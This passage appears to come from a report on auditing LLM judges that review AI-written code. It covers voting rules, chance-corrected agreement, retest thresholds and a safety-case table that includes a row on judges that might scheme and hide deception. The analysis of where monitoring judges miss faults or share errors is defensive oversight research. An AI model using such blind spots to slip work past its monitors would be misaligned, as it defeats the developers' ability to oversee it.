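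On 100 questions that the network had not seen in training, UDA reduced the spread between judges by 63.4%. The average correlation between a judge's ratings and human ones rose from 0.65 to 0.81. However, averaging the ten judges' original ratings gave a correlation of 0.89. UDA is therefore mainly useful to someone who can run the full panel once for training but can run only one judge afterwards.

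Agreement between judges was a poor guide to accuracy. When the researchers removed the information about the judge's own answer, the judges agreed slightly more with one another, but their correlation with human judgments fell to 0.51, below its starting value.

Zhang and colleagues prove that, in a simplified version of UDA, moving judges towards their average can't increase their total bias. Suppose three judges' ratings of a model are off by 60, −20 and 20 points, a total error of 100 ignoring signs. Their average error is 20, and moving each judge halfway towards it gives errors of 40, 0 and 20, a total of 60. But if all three overrate the model by 20 points, nothing changes. The researchers acknowledge that UDA could reinforce a bias that most judges share. UDA also rates models rather than single pieces of work, so it would not help the developer decide whether to accept a code change.

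### Choosing and combining judges

Using an unrelated judge removes self-preference and may reduce shared errors, but a panel of different models can still provide far fewer independent votes than it has members, as Kohli's panel of nine did. Podkopaev (2026), in *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?*, recommends giving less weight to judges whose outputs are highly correlated. Where gold labels exist, how often the judges make the same mistakes is a better measure than how correlated their outputs are.

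A panel's voting rule can matter as much as its members. With AICET's 14 lenient judges, majority voting reduced the worst-case error only from 17.6% to 14.8%. Rejecting an output when at least four of the 14 judges called it invalid reduced the error to 2.8%. This rule also handled missing or malformed verdicts better, which made up nearly a tenth of all verdicts.

Suppose each of the 14 judges catches 25% of bad outputs, wrongly rejects 4% of good ones, and errs independently. A majority vote would then catch only about 1% of bad outputs. Rejecting any output that at least four judges reject would catch about 48%, while wrongly rejecting only 0.2% of good ones. Real judges share errors, so the gain would be smaller, and the best number of votes has to be found by testing against gold labels.

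MagicSchool had the opposite problem. Only 0.6% of its judges' flags pointed to a real failure, and the false alarms distracted analysts from problems that required product changes. According to Russell, the company ran each judge several times and kept a flag only if every run agreed. It also softened the rubrics and chose a suitable model for each judge. The share of correct flags rose to 49%, and the judges still caught every case in the set of egregious failures.

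That set contains only the worst cases, so the result doesn't show what happened to subtler ones. A judge that notices a fault on 90% of runs would flag it on all three runs only 73% of the time. Requiring unanimous flags is reasonable when there are too many false alarms for the staff to handle. But in safety review, where a missed fault does more harm than an extra check, the developer should usually send the work to a person even if only a few runs flag it.

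People can also focus on the work that the judge is likely to get wrong. Chen and colleagues suggest measuring how well a model performs a type of task before using it to judge that task. They would then send each piece of work to the strongest judge for its subject, and have human reviewers check work in the areas where the judges are known to be weak. The developer could have its older model attempt a sample of the newest model's coding tasks, then ask staff to read the approved changes in the areas where the older model failed most often.

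### Google's guidance

*Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a three-part method for auditing AI judges that Google published in October 2026. Teams first run the judge several times on the same output and measure how much the scores vary, since large swings suggest that the rubric is ambiguous. They then compare its verdicts with those of human experts, using a measure that corrects for chance agreement. Finally, they use several judges, with separate ones for criteria such as accuracy and tone, and at least two different models grading the same output.

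The advice about chance is sound. The judge from the start of this report approved 940 of 950 sound changes and 20 of 50 faulty ones, so it agreed with the gold labels 97% of the time. But a judge that approved 96% of changes at random would have agreed 91.4% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a common chance-corrected measure, is (0.97 − 0.914) ÷ (1 − 0.914), or 0.65, and a judge that approves everything scores zero. Kappa doesn't measure the false pass rate, which was 40% here, so that rate still has to be reported beside it.

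Google also suggests that agreement between models can help a team notice when its judges are getting worse, without immediate human review. A sudden disagreement would be a useful warning, but continued agreement is weaker evidence that the judges are still grading well. Two judges that miss the same kind of error will keep agreeing even as more work with that error gets through. Repeated runs have a similar limit, because a judge with a strong bias can give consistent grades.

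### What to add to a safety case

An audit describes one judge at one time, so a safety case that relies on it should specify when the result stops being valid. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends the same for the inability argument, including how long it remains valid and what observed behaviour would invalidate it. The paper notes that developers are building many of the abilities that would undermine an inability argument, because those abilities also make products more useful.

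For the developer in the running example, the additions could look like this.

| Failure | Claim | Evidence | When to retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing faults | The judge approves fewer than 1% of the newest model's serious faults | No misses on 300 distinct faults like those in real use | Someone finds a serious fault in approved work, or the judge or its prompt changes |
| Self-preference | The judge never grades its own work | Records of which model wrote and graded each change | The judge starts to write or edit code |
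| Favouring or sharing errors with related models | The judge catches a fault as often in the newest model's code as in an unrelated author's | The same faults planted in both, with results by author | The graded model changes, or one model trains on the other's text |
| A wrong standard | Notes, lists and confident wording don't change verdicts | Rewrites with the fault left in place | The graded model trains on the judge's verdicts, or a new kind of task arrives |
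| An inherited disposition | Fine-tuning did not make the judge more lenient | The same audit before and after, under every system prompt in use | Any further fine-tuning |
| Scheming | The judge can't plan a deception and hide it | Tests of stealth and situational awareness | The judge gains new abilities, tools or memory |

The last row supports the others, because if the judge could scheme, its good results in the audit would be weaker evidence.

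Some changes happen without an obvious event that would prompt a retest, so the developer also needs routine checks. FORSMILE's *NetflixのAI審査員（LLM-as-a-Judge）* (2026) describes how Netflix checks a judge that reviews AI-written explanations of why a viewer might like a title. People regrade about 300 items a week, and if the judge has drifted from their verdicts, it is adjusted. Another model compares the judge's reasons with ones people wrote, which could expose a judge that reaches the right verdict by the wrong standard. A person must approve any change to the rubric, and staff can restore the previous version.

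A routine check needs a threshold that chance will rarely cross. Suppose the developer gives its older model 300 new planted faults each month and has claimed a false pass rate of no more than 1%. If the true rate is exactly 1%, the judge will miss three faults on average, and seven or more in about 3% of months. Retesting whenever the judge misses at least seven would therefore produce a false alarm about once in 30 months. The check would detect a rise to 5% in about 99% of months, but a rise to 2% in only about 39%, so a small deterioration could take several months to detect.

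When a judge fails a check, the developer should recheck the work it has approved since it last passed one, starting with the changes that could do the most harm. Until the judge passes a new audit, a person should review its approvals as well as its flags.
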